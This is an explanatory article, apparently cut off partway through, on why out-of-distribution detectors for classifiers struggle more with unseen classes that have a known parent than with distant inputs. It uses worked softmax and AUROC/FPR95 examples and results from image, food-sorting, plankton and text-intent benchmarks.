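# Why new classes with a known parent are harder to reject than distant inputs

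## What makes an unfamiliar input near or far?

An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples and assigns every picture it receives to one of them. These are the known classes, also called in-distribution (ID) classes. Once in use, the classifier will eventually receive an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one whose true class is not among the known classes. OOD detection is the branch of machine learning that tries to catch such inputs before anyone relies on the label. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), gives the example of a food classifier to which someone uploads a selfie. The system should refuse the picture or hand it to a person instead of labelling it as a dish.

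A selfie has little in common with any dish, so it is a "far" OOD input. Many OOD inputs are much more closely related to the known classes, and these are called "near".

### How a classifier arrives at a label

Take a classifier with four known classes: husky, beagle, tabby and lynx. When a photograph comes in, an encoder (usually a deep neural network) turns it into a long list of numbers, the features, which summarise what is in the picture. A final linear layer turns the features into four raw scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all four. With z_k for the logit of class k:

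p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + exp(z_3) + exp(z_4))

Suppose a photograph of a husky produces the logits 6, 3, 1 and 0. Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 94% for husky, 5% for beagle and less than 1% for each of the two cat classes. A photograph of an airplane produces low logits for all four classes, 1.0, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7, which softmax converts to 32%, 26%, 19% and 23%. The classifier still labels the airplane "husky", because the four probabilities must add up to 100%, husky has the largest share, and there is no option for "none of these".

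Bendale and Boult pointed out in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) that a network built for a closed set of classes must assign every image to one of them, however strange the image is. They replaced the network's last step with OpenMax, a layer that estimates the probability that an input comes from an unknown class. A simpler approach leaves the network unchanged and adds a detector, a separate test that can reject the input.

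### A small taxonomy

To call one input nearer than another, one needs some measure of how closely classes are related. A taxonomy supplies it. This is a tree in which each class sits under a broader parent class and the known classes are leaves. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, a method for placing unfamiliar inputs in such a tree, use dogs and cats as their illustration, and a version of it will do here:

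```
object (root)
├── dog
│   ├── husky       known
│   ├── beagle      known
│   └── malamute    unseen, near
├── cat
│   ├── tabby       known
│   └── lynx        known
└── vehicle
    └── airplane    unseen, far
```

The training data contained no malamutes or airplanes, so a photograph of either is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input. The malamute is a near input (near-OOD) because its parent class, dog, also contains known classes. The airplane is a far input (far-OOD) because the only parent it shares with any known class is the root.

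Hop distance measures how far an unseen class is from the known classes. It is the number of levels from the unseen class up to its nearest ancestor in the tree that also has a known class below it. Malamute has a hop distance of one because its parent, dog, has a known class below it. Airplane has a hop distance of two because its parent, vehicle, has no known class below it, and the next ancestor that does is the root.

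Every unseen class can be placed in the tree of known classes by moving up to its closest known ancestor. To build their test data, Wallin and colleagues start from a complete taxonomy and delete nodes at various depths, along with everything below them, to leave the known tree. Each deleted class then takes the label of its closest surviving ancestor. If malamute is deleted, it takes the label "dog", the most specific correct description of a malamute in the known tree. If vehicle is deleted, airplane is assigned to the root. Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition* (2018), treat all the unseen classes under one parent as a single class because nothing in training could separate them, so an unseen poodle and an unseen malamute are both labeled as a dog of no known breed.

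Whether an input is near or far depends on which classes are known. An airplane is far if the known classes are dogs and cats. But one of the data sets in *ProHOC* consists entirely of aircraft, arranged by manufacturer, family and variant. If the Boeing 737-500 is missing from the training data, it is a near input because other variants of the 737 are known.

The breadth of the known classes also matters. In *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework*, Urrea-Castaño, Segura-Kunsagi and colleagues (2025) draw the line between near and far much as above, with cocker and Labrador as known classes, husky as the near input and birds as the far ones. They then consider a classifier whose classes are canines and felines. A Shih Tzu is a canine even if the training pictures include none, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. By the same reasoning, a malamute is OOD only for a classifier with classes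 as narrow as husky and beagle.

### Nearness by degrees

In a tree with two levels below the root, near and far cover every case. Real taxonomies are deeper. Lang, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition*, built a benchmark from iNat2021, a collection of 2.7 million photographs of 10,000 species, with the ranks of biology as the levels of the tree. One of their classifiers has 745 bird species as its known classes. They grouped the unseen species by the smallest hop distance to any known bird:

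| Hops | Narrowest rank shared with a known bird | Unseen species |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | genus | 297 |
| 2 | family | 180 |
| 3 | order | 170 |
| 4 | class (birds) | 94 |
| 5 | phylum | 930 |
| 6 | kingdom | 2,972 |
| 7 | domain | 4,607 |

The first row is near by any standard, and the last row, plants and fungi, is far. A squirrel, at five hops, is not a bird but is more closely related to one than a fern is, so calling it near or far is a matter of convention. With a tree like this, the hop count is more informative than either word.

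Hop distance is also only a stand-in for visual similarity, which is what an image classifier has to work with. Lang and colleagues explicitly assume that the two go together. That seems reasonable for birds but can fail badly for household objects. In the tree that Wallin and colleagues took from the ImageNet collection of photographs, analog clock and digital clock were siblings, while computer keyboard was nine edges away from laptop computer. They rearranged the tree before using it. Some benchmarks don't use a tree and define "near" differently. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reserves the term for data sets that differ from the training data in their classes but not obviously in their visual style.

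### Scores, thresholds and two measures

A binary detector computes one score per input and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the input and keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, it rejects the input. A good score is high for known classes and low for everything else.

The standard baseline is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). MSP is the probability of the top class, which was 94% for the husky photograph above and 32% for the airplane. Another common score is the maximum logit, the largest raw output before softmax, which was 6 for the husky and 1 for the airplane. The two scores can rank inputs differently because adding the same amount to all four logits raises the maximum logit but leaves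 every probability unchanged.

Researchers judge detectors mostly by two figures, and both are easy to work out by hand. Here are some invented MSP scores, in percent, for 20 photographs of known classes, five of malamutes and five of airplanes:

| Photographs | Scores |
|---|---|
| Known classes | 99, 98, 97, 96, 95, 93, 92, 91, 90, 88, 87, 85, 83, 81, 78, 74, 70, 66, 60, 41 |
| Malamutes | 94, 86, 72, 63, 50 |
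| Airplanes | 68, 55, 45, 38, 30 |

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random known-class input scores higher than a random OOD input. A detector that guesses at random gets 50% and a perfect one gets 100%. Pairing each of the 20 known photographs with each of the five malamutes gives 100 pairs. The malamute that scores 94 has five known photographs above it, the one that scores 86 has 11, and the other three have 16, 18 and 19. The known photograph therefore scores higher in 69 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC for malamutes is 69%. The same count for the airplanes is 17 + 19 + 19 + 20 + 20 = 95, so their AUROC is 95%.

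FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of known-class inputs. Lower is better. In the example, 95% means 19 of the 20 known photographs, which puts the threshold at 60. Four of the five malamutes and one of the five airplanes reach it, giving FPR95s of 80% and 20% respectively. FPR stands for "false positive rate", where "positive" means known. Some analyses, including one by Hendrycks and Gimpel, count the OOD inputs as the positives instead, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

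AUROC covers every possible threshold, while FPR95 is closer to what an operator experiences because it uses a single threshold, one that rejects one legitimate input in 20. An operator can set that threshold with known-class pictures alone, without needing the unfamiliar pictures that will cause trouble, which aren't available in advance. In practice the two measures mostly agree. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, tested an addition to existing detectors across many networks and benchmarks and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the two measures.

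### Neighbouring problems

Most researchers use "OOD detection" to mean detecting semantic shift, which is a change in which classes appear. Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while their classes stay the same. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, illustrate the two with a self-driving car's vision system that has learned to recognise cars by day. A bicycle is a semantic shift because it belongs to a new category, while a car at night is a covariate shift because only the light has changed.

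The formal definitions are less settled than the example suggests. Papers agree on covariate shift, which *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of inputs but not in the distribution of labels given an input. For semantic shift, Wang and colleagues at one point say that the labels change while the distribution of images stays fixed. This definition doesn't easily fit a malamute, which introduces new images as well as a new class. Yang, Zhou and colleagues handle this better by noting that a change in the classes also changes the images. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem in a second definition, which divides an image's attributes into those that determine its category, such as the shape of a bird's beak, and those that can vary without changing it. Semantic shift changes the first kind of attribute, and covariate shift changes the second.

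The two shifts call for different responses. A husky in a pencil sketch or a snowstorm is still a husky, and the classifier should normally label it as one. Yang, Zhou and colleagues allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where it may be better for a system to reject any input that departs from its training data. The two shifts can also occur together, as they would if the airplane photograph were a grainy satellite image.

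Confusing two known classes is a different problem from failing to reject a new one. If a classifier gives a blurred beagle 45% for husky and 40% for beagle, its answer is wrong and uncertain, but beagle is still one of the classes it was trained on. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the same score, MSP, to detect both misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs, and they reported the results separately. Vaze and colleagues stress this distinction in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021), where the task is to detect whether an image differs in meaning from the training classes, regardless of how uncertain the model is about its prediction.

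Open-set recognition is nearly the same task as OOD detection. It requires a system to classify the known classes accurately and to detect inputs from any others. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that the two differ mainly in convention. Open-set researchers usually split one data set into known and unknown classes, while OOD researchers treat a whole data set as known and take unknown inputs from others. Open-set researchers also discourage the use of extra training data, and OOD detection covers a wider range of tasks. Wang and colleagues tested methods from each field on both fields' benchmarks and found that those that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) judged in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the boundary between the fields had effectively disappeared.

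The same survey describes a change in what "unknown" means. CLIP, a model trained on a vast number of captioned images, can classify pictures against any list of class names a user types in. Its training data very likely included malamutes. For such a model, an input is OOD if it fits none of the names on the list, even if similar pictures appeared in training.

### What a mistake costs

Wildlife and plant identification apps often receive near inputs, since an unrecorded species usually has recorded relatives. Lang and colleagues give the example of an app that separates poisonous mushrooms from similar-looking edible ones. If a dangerous species is missing from the training data and resembles a safe one, the app may label it as the safe one, and someone may eat it. Mislabeling a distant input, such as a photograph of an airplane, as a mushroom would not cause this harm.

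*ProHOC* gives an example from driving. A sensor model has learned to recognize bicycles, electric scooters and mopeds, all of which much of the rest of the system treats as slow-moving vehicles. Then it encounters a unicycle or a penny-farthing. Simply rejecting the input gives the system little to act on, so Wallin and colleagues would have the model name the parent class, slow-moving vehicle. They call this task hierarchical open-set classification in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (2026). Mistaking the unicycle for a bicycle is probably a milder error than mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one, because the car should slow down for either vehicle. Edible and poisonous mushrooms can also share a parent class, but knowing that class is not enough to decide whether to eat one.

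## How much harder are near inputs to reject?

In most published tests, a detector's AUROC is roughly 5 to 20 percentage points lower on near inputs than on far ones. The gap depends on the detector, the known classes and what the testers count as near. In some tests it nearly disappears, and in a few, far inputs are harder to reject.

### Birds and insects at one to seven hops

The best-controlled evidence comes from iNat2021-OSR, Lang and colleagues' benchmark of wild species photographs. They trained one classifier on 745 bird species and another on 1,501 insect species. For each classifier, they set aside unseen species at every distance from one hop, where a known species shares the genus, to seven hops.

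The known species are the same at every distance, and all the photographs come from one collection. A change in AUROC between two hops and five therefore can't come from the classifier or the photographs of known species.

Lang and colleagues also trained every network from scratch. Researchers with smaller data sets usually start from a network already trained on ImageNet. But ImageNet has 269 classes of wild animals that may overlap with iNat2021, so such a network might already have been trained on images of a supposedly new bird.

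With the maximum logit as the score, the AUROC for one-hop species was 68.0% for birds and 75.3% for insects, averaged over five separately trained networks. An unseen bird from a known genus therefore outscores a known bird about one time in three, and the rate for insects is about one in four.

Combining five networks into an ensemble raised the figures slightly, to 70.1% for birds and 78.0% for insects. Lang and colleagues used the ensembles to compare the maximum logit with two other scores, one based on how much the five networks disagree about an input and the other on the distance from the input's features to those of the most similar training picture. Both did worse at one hop, where the disagreement score reached 67.0% for birds and 74.6% for insects, and the distance score reached 64.1% and 72.6%.

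For the longer distances, Lang and colleagues published curves rather than exact numbers. AUROC generally rises with hop distance for all three scores, with a break between four and five hops, where the unseen species are no longer birds (or insects). Up to four hops, the unseen species differ from the known ones in ways that the known species also differ from each other. Beyond that, they lie completely outside what the classifier has learned to tell apart.

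The AUROC rises with distance except from six hops to seven, where it drops. The seven-hop species are plants and fungi, which should be the easiest to reject. Lang and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation that plants often appear in the background of the bird and insect photographs, so a picture of leaves looks partly familiar. That seems plausible. The maximum logit is the best score up to six hops, and disagreement between networks is the best at seven.

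Some of the difference between birds and insects probably comes from how accurately each classifier identifies known species, rather than from the unseen species. The bird classifier names the right species for only 67.4% of known-bird photographs, compared with 82.9% for the insect classifier. A known bird that is hard to identify will tend to get a low score, and an unseen bird can then easily score higher. This makes the 68.0% hard to compare with results from other data sets, but it doesn't affect the comparison between hops, because the known birds are the same at every hop.

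Lang and colleagues show eight photographs of unseen one-hop birds that received some of the highest scores. The classifier mistook each one for a known species in the same genus, with confidence above 90% in five cases. Most people who aren't birdwatchers would also have trouble telling the species apart.

### The standard test on ImageNet

Most OOD researchers use ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, as their set of known classes. The current version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark pairs it with two near test sets and three far ones.

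The first near set, SSB-hard, consists of classes from the much larger ImageNet-21K collection that are close in meaning to the 1,000 known classes. The second, NINCO, has only 5,879 photographs in 64 classes. In older ImageNet test sets, some of the supposedly unknown pictures contain a known class, such as an airplane in a picture of the sky (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026, *ICONIC-444*). NINCO was designed to avoid this problem.

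The far sets are more mixed. iNaturalist contains photographs of plants. Textures contains close-ups of surfaces and patterns, with no object or scene. OpenImage-O contains varied everyday photographs, selected by hand to exclude the known classes.

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports recent scores on all five sets for 18 existing detectors, which it uses as baselines for its own method. The table gives its results, in percentages, for two of these detectors, MSP and ViM, on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. ViM is later than MSP and combines the logits with a measure of how much of an input's feature vector lies in directions where the training pictures' feature vectors have only small components.

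| Test set | MSP AUROC | MSP FPR95 | ViM AUROC | ViM FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard (near) | 72.1 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 80.6 |
| NINCO (near) | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.6 | 61.9 |
| **Near average** | **76.0** | **65.7** | **72.0** | **71.3** |
| iNaturalist (far) | 88.4 | 43.3 | 89.4 | 30.9 |
| Textures (far) | 82.4 | 60.9 | 98.0 | 10.6 |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 84.9 | 50.1 | 90.5 | 33.1 |
| **Far average** | **85.2** | **51.5** | **92.6** | **24.9** |

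AUROC is 9 points lower on near inputs than on far ones for MSP, and 21 points lower for ViM. At the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs (FPR95), ViM wrongly accepts about a quarter of the far inputs and almost three quarters of the near ones.

ViM beats MSP by 7 points on the far sets but loses to it by 4 on the near sets, and both differences widen its gap between far and near. An operator who expects mostly near inputs would be better off with MSP, the older and simpler detector, at least on this network.

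On ResNet-50, the other 16 detectors also have a lower AUROC on near inputs than on far ones, and the gap across all 18 ranges from 9 to 22 points. Shin and Kim also ran the detectors on two transformer networks, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The best far score on each of the three networks was between 93% and 96%, but no detector scored above 80.1% on near inputs on any of them.

The choice of network can matter more than the difference between near and far. One of the 18 detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from an input's features to the nearest class average, scaled by how much the features vary in the training data. On ResNet-50 it scores 55.4% on near inputs, which is barely better than guessing, and 74.1% on far ones. On ViT-B/16 it scores 79.0% and 92.7%, so it rejects near inputs on ViT-B/16 better than far inputs on ResNet-50.

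Near inputs also vary in difficulty. SSB-hard is 8 points harder than NINCO for MSP and 13 points harder for ViM. MSP's 8-point difference is almost as large as its whole gap between near and far inputs.

These results are harder to interpret than those of the bird experiment. The five test sets come from different sources, so the far pictures differ from ImageNet in appearance as well as in class. A detector might reject a Textures close-up because it shows no object, which has little to do with how distant its class is in a taxonomy. We can't tell from the averages alone how much each difference contributes to the ImageNet gap.

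### Food on a sorting machine

Krumpl and colleagues removed most of the differences in look by photographing everything on the same industrial sorting machine, against a blue background. Their data set, ICONIC-444, contains 3.1 million pictures of small objects falling past the camera, in 387 classes of food and 57 classes of other things. They trained classifiers for four tasks: seven classes of almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 kinds of seeds and kernels, and 324 kinds of undamaged food.

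Near inputs here are all foods outside a given classifier's classes. This is looser than the taxonomic meaning, since pasta counts as near for the wheat classifier just as rye does. Far inputs are non-food objects, such as stones, broken glass and cigarette butts.

Krumpl and colleagues tested 22 detectors and averaged the results over the four tasks and two networks. Every detector had a lower AUROC on near inputs than on far ones, but the gap was only 2 to 10 points. MSP scored 79.9% on near inputs and 85.9% on far ones, and ViM scored 85.5% and 93.6%. The gap is probably smaller than on ImageNet because many of the near inputs aren't closely related to any known class, and the far inputs share their lighting and background with the food.

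Far inputs were also hard to reject. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the known food, MSP wrongly accepted 69% of near inputs and 61% of far ones. GRAM, the best detector, checks whether features at several layers of the network vary together as they did in training. It still wrongly accepted 36% of near inputs and 20% of far ones.

Krumpl and colleagues point out that a threshold that throws away 5% of good food is too wasteful for a real sorting plant, so they report results for one that accepts 99% of the known food. At that threshold, GRAM accepted 55% of near inputs and 37% of far ones, while MSP accepted 88% and 83%.

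Results for individual classes could be much worse than these averages. On the almond task, at the more lenient 95% setting, GRAM accepted 93% of rye flakes and 79% of blanched peanuts. It also accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts, which aren't food and which a person could easily tell from almonds.

### Requests in text

The same problem comes up in chatbots and voice assistants. Many of them use an intent classifier, which assigns each request to one of a fixed list of intents, such as reporting a lost bank card. A near input is a request about a familiar subject, such as banking, that matches none of the listed intents, while a far input is about a different subject.

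There is less evidence from text than from images, but it supports the same conclusion. *Are Pretrained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021) tested language models that had seen only a few examples of each intent. On two data sets built for this test, the models did not reliably detect requests that were on a familiar subject but matched no known intent. Detecting unmatched requests of any kind was difficult when the known intents were very similar to each other.

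*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) compares near and far inputs more directly. Its method tracks how a language model's internal features change from layer to layer and rejects a text if the changes are unusual. In the far test, the texts to reject came from other data sets and differed in both subject and style. In the near test, they came from the same data set as the known classes and differed only in meaning. The near test was substantially harder. The method had particular difficulty with CLINC150, a collection of short requests sorted into 150 intents. The intents were more finely divided than the model's features, so known and unknown requests had similar internal features. The paper treats this as a fundamental limit on detectors of this type that more tuning would not remove.

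The clearest definitions for text are those of Arshinov, Boriskin and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAutoNLU*, a software library for building text classifiers. They sort unknown requests into four groups:

- Close requests have an unseen intent from the same broad category as a known one. If "set an alarm" is known, "delete an alarm" could be close.
- Mid requests have an unseen intent from a different category in the same data set.
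- Far requests come from another data set with a different subject.
- Very far requests are computer-generated gibberish.

The close group is what a taxonomy would call near, so separate scores for each group could show how detection changes with distance. Arshinov and colleagues instead report a single F1 score per data set for all unknown requests together. F1 combines the share of unknown requests that the system catches with the share of its rejections that are correct, and its maximum is 1. For the version of the library trained without examples of unknown requests, the scores on four data sets ranged from 0.38 to 0.76. The test set they describe in detail contains equal parts mid, far and very far requests and no close ones, so even a breakdown by group would have left out the hardest case.

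### Where the gap shrinks or reverses

Some reversals show only that a detector has failed, because the order of two scores close to chance is weak evidence about which inputs are harder. Shin and Kim's results for ResNet-50 and the two transformers cover 54 combinations of detector and network, and the AUROC is higher for near inputs than for far ones in three of them. Two of the three involve ASH, which removes many of a network's feature activations before computing a score. ASH was the best of the 18 detectors on ResNet-50, with 78.2% on near inputs and 95.7% on far ones. On ViT-B/16 it scored 53.2% and 51.6%, and on Swin-T it fell below the chance level of 50% on both.

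Other cases are harder to dismiss. In the ImageNet table, MSP wrongly accepts 61% of the pictures in Textures, a far set, but only 57% of those in NINCO, a near one. On the almond task, Krumpl and colleagues repeated their tests with four larger or more modern networks, and MSP's gap between near and far inputs was between 1 and 3 points. On one of these networks, GRAM accepted 37% of near inputs and 42% of far ones.

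The clearest reversal comes from marine biology. Han, He and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, used pictures from Daya Bay, near Shenzhen, where researchers monitor the water for species such as jellyfish that can block the cooling systems of power plants. Their classifiers know 54 categories of plankton. The near inputs are 26 other categories, which are rarer or matter less for monitoring. There are two groups of far inputs. One contains things that the same camera picks up in the water, such as bubbles, particles and fragments of bodies. The other consists of seven unrelated image collections, including handwritten digits and house numbers. These are the AUROCs for three of the 22 detectors, in percent:

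| Detector | Near plankton | Bubbles and particles | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 94.4 | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.4 | 96.7 | >99.9 |
| ViM | 96.3 | 97.6 | >99.9 |

For the Mahalanobis distance and ViM, nearer inputs are harder to reject, as usual. For MSP the order is reversed, and the unrelated images are the hardest of the three groups. Part of this reversal is common, since 16 of the 22 detectors had a higher AUROC on near plankton than on bubbles and particles.

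Part of this may come from how Han and colleagues chose their networks. They tried up to nine networks for each detector and reported the best one, choosing separately for the near and far tests. The network for the near test only had to do well on one group, while the one for the far tests had to do well on average across two. This favours the near column slightly and could easily account for the 0.9 points between MSP's first two scores, but it is less likely to account for the 7 points between the first and the third. The Mahalanobis row doesn't have this problem, because the same type of network did best in both tests.

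The results also depend on what counts as near. Han and colleagues chose their near categories largely by how common and important they are, so many may have no close relative among the known categories. That would help explain why MSP reaches 94% here, while the maximum logit reached only 68% on birds from a known genus. Body fragments count as far, but they may look much like plankton.

Krumpl and colleagues found something similar when they tested their food classifiers on ordinary photographs of animals, plants, places and textures. The maximum logit had an AUROC of 78.3% on near inputs and 85.1% on far ones, but only 69.4% on these photographs. Ten of the 22 detectors did worse on the photographs than on unfamiliar food. ViM and GRAM, which use the network's features, did better on the photographs than on any images from the sorting machine, with AUROCs of 97.1% and almost 100% respectively.

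The maximum logit's FPR95 is less alarming than its AUROC, at 55% for the photographs and 59% for near inputs. The detector rejects nearly half of the photographs, and these barely lower the AUROC because at least 95% of the known food scores higher than they do. The low AUROC must therefore come from the photographs it accepts. The averages imply that known food outscores an accepted photograph slightly less than half the time, but outscores accepted unfamiliar food about two times in three. An unrelated photograph that the detector accepts therefore typically scores about as high as the food the classifier was trained on.

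## Why do confidence scores miss a new class with a known parent?

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is low only when a classifier divides its probability among several known classes. Given a photograph of a malamute, the classifier may instead assign nearly all the probability to "husky", because the animal is clearly not a cat and, among the known dogs, looks much more like a husky than a beagle.

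### Splitting the probability at the parent

Take the classifier with four known classes again: husky, beagle, tabby and lynx. Its probability for "dog" is the sum of its probabilities for husky and beagle. The probability for husky is then the product of two factors, where x is the photograph and the vertical bar means "given":

p(husky | x) = p(dog | x) × p(husky | dog, x)

The equation holds for any softmax classifier, even one trained without a taxonomy. *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* (Chen, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2022) describes a classifier that computes each factor with a separate softmax, one at each branching of the tree, and multiplies the factors along the path from the root to a leaf. The classifier can also stop partway and predict "dog".

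In an ordinary classifier, the two factors depend on different comparisons. The cat logits cancel out of the second factor, which leaves only the gap between the two dogs:

p(husky | dog, x) = 1 / (1 + exp(z_beagle − z_husky))

The first factor depends on how the two dog logits compare with the two cat logits. Here are both factors for three photographs, with invented logits in the order husky, beagle, tabby, lynx:

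| Photograph | Logits | p(dog) | p(husky given dog) | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 9, 4, 1, 0 | >99.9% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Malamute | 7.5, 4, 1, 0 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 96.9% |
| Airplane | 2, 1.5, 1, 1.5 | 62.2% | 62.2% | 38.7% |

The airplane resembles none of the four classes, so both of its factors are low. With more parents in the tree, the first factor could fall much further. An input that matched 20 parents equally well would get 5% for each. The malamute's first factor is almost as high as the husky's because a malamute is a dog. Only the second factor can show that the breed is new, but at 97.1% it gives little sign of this.

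### Raising the threshold

A threshold of 80% rejects the airplane but accepts the malamute as a husky. Rejecting the malamute too requires a threshold above 96.9%, which also rejects many real huskies. For example, a husky half hidden by snow might have the logits 7, 4, 1 and 0, which give an MSP of about 95%, so the detector would reject it.

To put rough numbers on this trade-off, suppose the husky logit follows a bell curve across photographs, with a mean of 9 for huskies and 7.5 for malamutes, and a standard deviation of 1.5 for both. Suppose also that the other three logits stay at 4, 1 and 0.

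| MSP threshold | Huskies wrongly rejected | Malamutes wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 91% |
| 92% | 5% | 75% |
| 97% | 17% | 49% |
| 99% | 41% | 22% |

No threshold in the table works well for both breeds. The AUROC is 76% and the FPR95 is about 74%. The spread is invented, but these figures are close to the 72% AUROC and 75% FPR95 that Shin and Kim measured for MSP on SSB-hard, the harder of the two near sets for ImageNet.

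Real classifiers also tend to give high confidence to nearly all known images, so those images can't score much higher than the malamute. In *ShiftGuard* (2026), a ten-class image classifier had a mean MSP of 98.1% on 1,000 known images, although it labelled only 92.4% of them correctly. The malamute's 96.9% would be only 1.2 percentage points below that mean.

### When two siblings tie

A threshold on MSP does reject a near input that falls between two known siblings. Suppose an unseen breed looks equally like a husky and a beagle, with the logits 7.5, 7.5, 1 and 0. The first factor is still 99.9%, but the second is 50%, so the MSP is about 50% and a threshold of 80% rejects the photograph. The MSP drops below 80% once the husky and beagle logits are within about 1.4 of each other. With the husky logit at 7.5, for example, a beagle logit of 5.5 gives an MSP of 88% and one of 6.5 gives 73%.

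Whether a detector catches a new breed therefore depends on which other breeds are known. If husky were the only known dog, the second factor would always be 100%, so the detector could never reject a malamute because of uncertainty between breeds.

Images of known classes can also get nearly equal scores for two classes. In *ShiftGuard*, the classifier's most common errors were labelling dogs as cats (67 images) and cats as dogs (66). A detector that rejects images when two similar classes get nearly equal scores will reject many images of known classes along with the new breeds.

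### Evidence from trained networks

In *A Unified Benchmark for the Unknown Detection Capability of Deep Neural Networks*, Kim, Koo and Hwang (2021) examined how a classifier distributes probability among known classes when shown images from unseen ones. They used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 parent classes of five classes each. They trained the classifier on two classes under each parent and used the other three as near inputs. For each unseen class, they averaged the softmax outputs over all its images. In these averages, the known siblings of near classes had relatively high probabilities, while for most far classes the probability was spread widely.

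In a second test, with 200 known ImageNet classes, near inputs generally had higher MSPs than far ones. Near inputs also scored slightly higher than images from known classes that the classifier had mislabelled. A threshold low enough to accept most of these mislabelled images would also accept most near inputs.

One score that Chen and colleagues tried tests the factorisation more directly. It is the lowest entropy of any decision on the path from root to leaf, where entropy measures how evenly a softmax spreads its probability. The score is high, marking an input as unfamiliar, only if every decision on the path is uncertain. If near inputs produce low entropy in the upper decisions, the score should detect far inputs well and near ones badly.

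On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the entropy score had an AUROC of 98.0% for far classes, whose whole branch was missing from the training data, and 69.1% for near classes, where only a single leaf was missing. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) on an ordinary classifier had a smaller gap, with 92.6% and 72.5%. The near figures are rough because they rest on only two unseen classes, and the entropy score varied a lot between training runs. On the full ImageNet, the entropy score fell to 53.0% for near classes, close to chance, but it was also poor for far ones, at 69.4%.

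*Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) provides indirect support. It proposes a training loss that makes it hard for an input to get high confidence if it is unfamiliar in every respect. With the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as the known classes, the loss raised MSP's AUROC from 88.2% to 94.3% on photographs of house numbers, but only from 86.1% to 87.0% on CIFAR-100, the near set. We would expect this difference if near inputs are unfamiliar in just a few respects.

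Kim and colleagues' results on small photographs fit this pattern less well. MSP's AUROC was about the same on near inputs (72.2%) as on four far sets (70.5% to 74.9%). The taxonomy may be partly responsible. One of its parent classes contains lawn mowers, rockets, streetcars, tanks and tractors, and an unseen rocket probably doesn't look much like any of its siblings. Some of the far inputs also received high confidence.

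### Familiar features

Each logit is a weighted sum of the network's features. In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose that logit-based detectors work mainly by detecting that familiar features are missing, and hardly at all by detecting new ones.

A husky might activate features for pointed ears, thick fur and a curled tail, which all raise the husky logit. A malamute activates nearly all of these features, so its husky logit is high too, while an airplane activates few of them and gets low logits. The network may not have learned the details that separate a malamute from a husky, such as a heavier muzzle, if they didn't help it tell huskies from beagles and cats during training. Detectors that measure distances between features would then also have trouble telling the two apart.

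Dietterich and Guyer counted active features in a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images of known classes activated about ten features above a chosen threshold, compared with about six for images of the other four classes.

They then trained a classifier on eight classes of everyday objects and tested it on seven others. To find the features that respond to the object rather than the background, they blurred the object in each known image and noted which features became weaker. For each image of an unseen class, they calculated how much each kind of feature lowered the top logit relative to an average known image. In the image with the lowest top logit, missing object features lowered it by 6.2 points. Features that grow stronger when the object disappears, and that count against the class, lowered it by another 1.1. Everything else lowered it by less than 0.2.

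Across all 857 images of unseen classes, the shortfall from missing object features explained nearly all the variation in the score. In the images with the highest top logits, these features contributed more than they do in an average known image. Lang and colleagues call it the "familiarity trap" when a model confidently mistakes a new class for a known class that closely resembles it.

The experiment supports the hypothesis well for unseen classes in general, but the analysis didn't separate them by distance from the known classes. The seven unseen classes included cats, which are fairly close to the known dogs, as well as buses and sofas. Applying the result to malamutes is therefore an inference, though a natural one.

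The hypothesis also predicts that known objects will be mistaken for new ones when they are partly hidden. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the known objects, the AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0%. They also expect confidence scores to miss a new object when a familiar one appears in the same picture, because the familiar one keeps the top logit high. They compare the networks to kittens in a 1970 experiment. Kittens raised among vertical lines later played with a rod held upright but ignored one held horizontally.

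### Doubt about the label and doubt about membership

Softmax takes for granted that the input belongs to one of the known classes. Making this assumption explicit adds a third factor:

p(husky | x) = p(known | x) × p(dog | known, x) × p(husky | dog, x)

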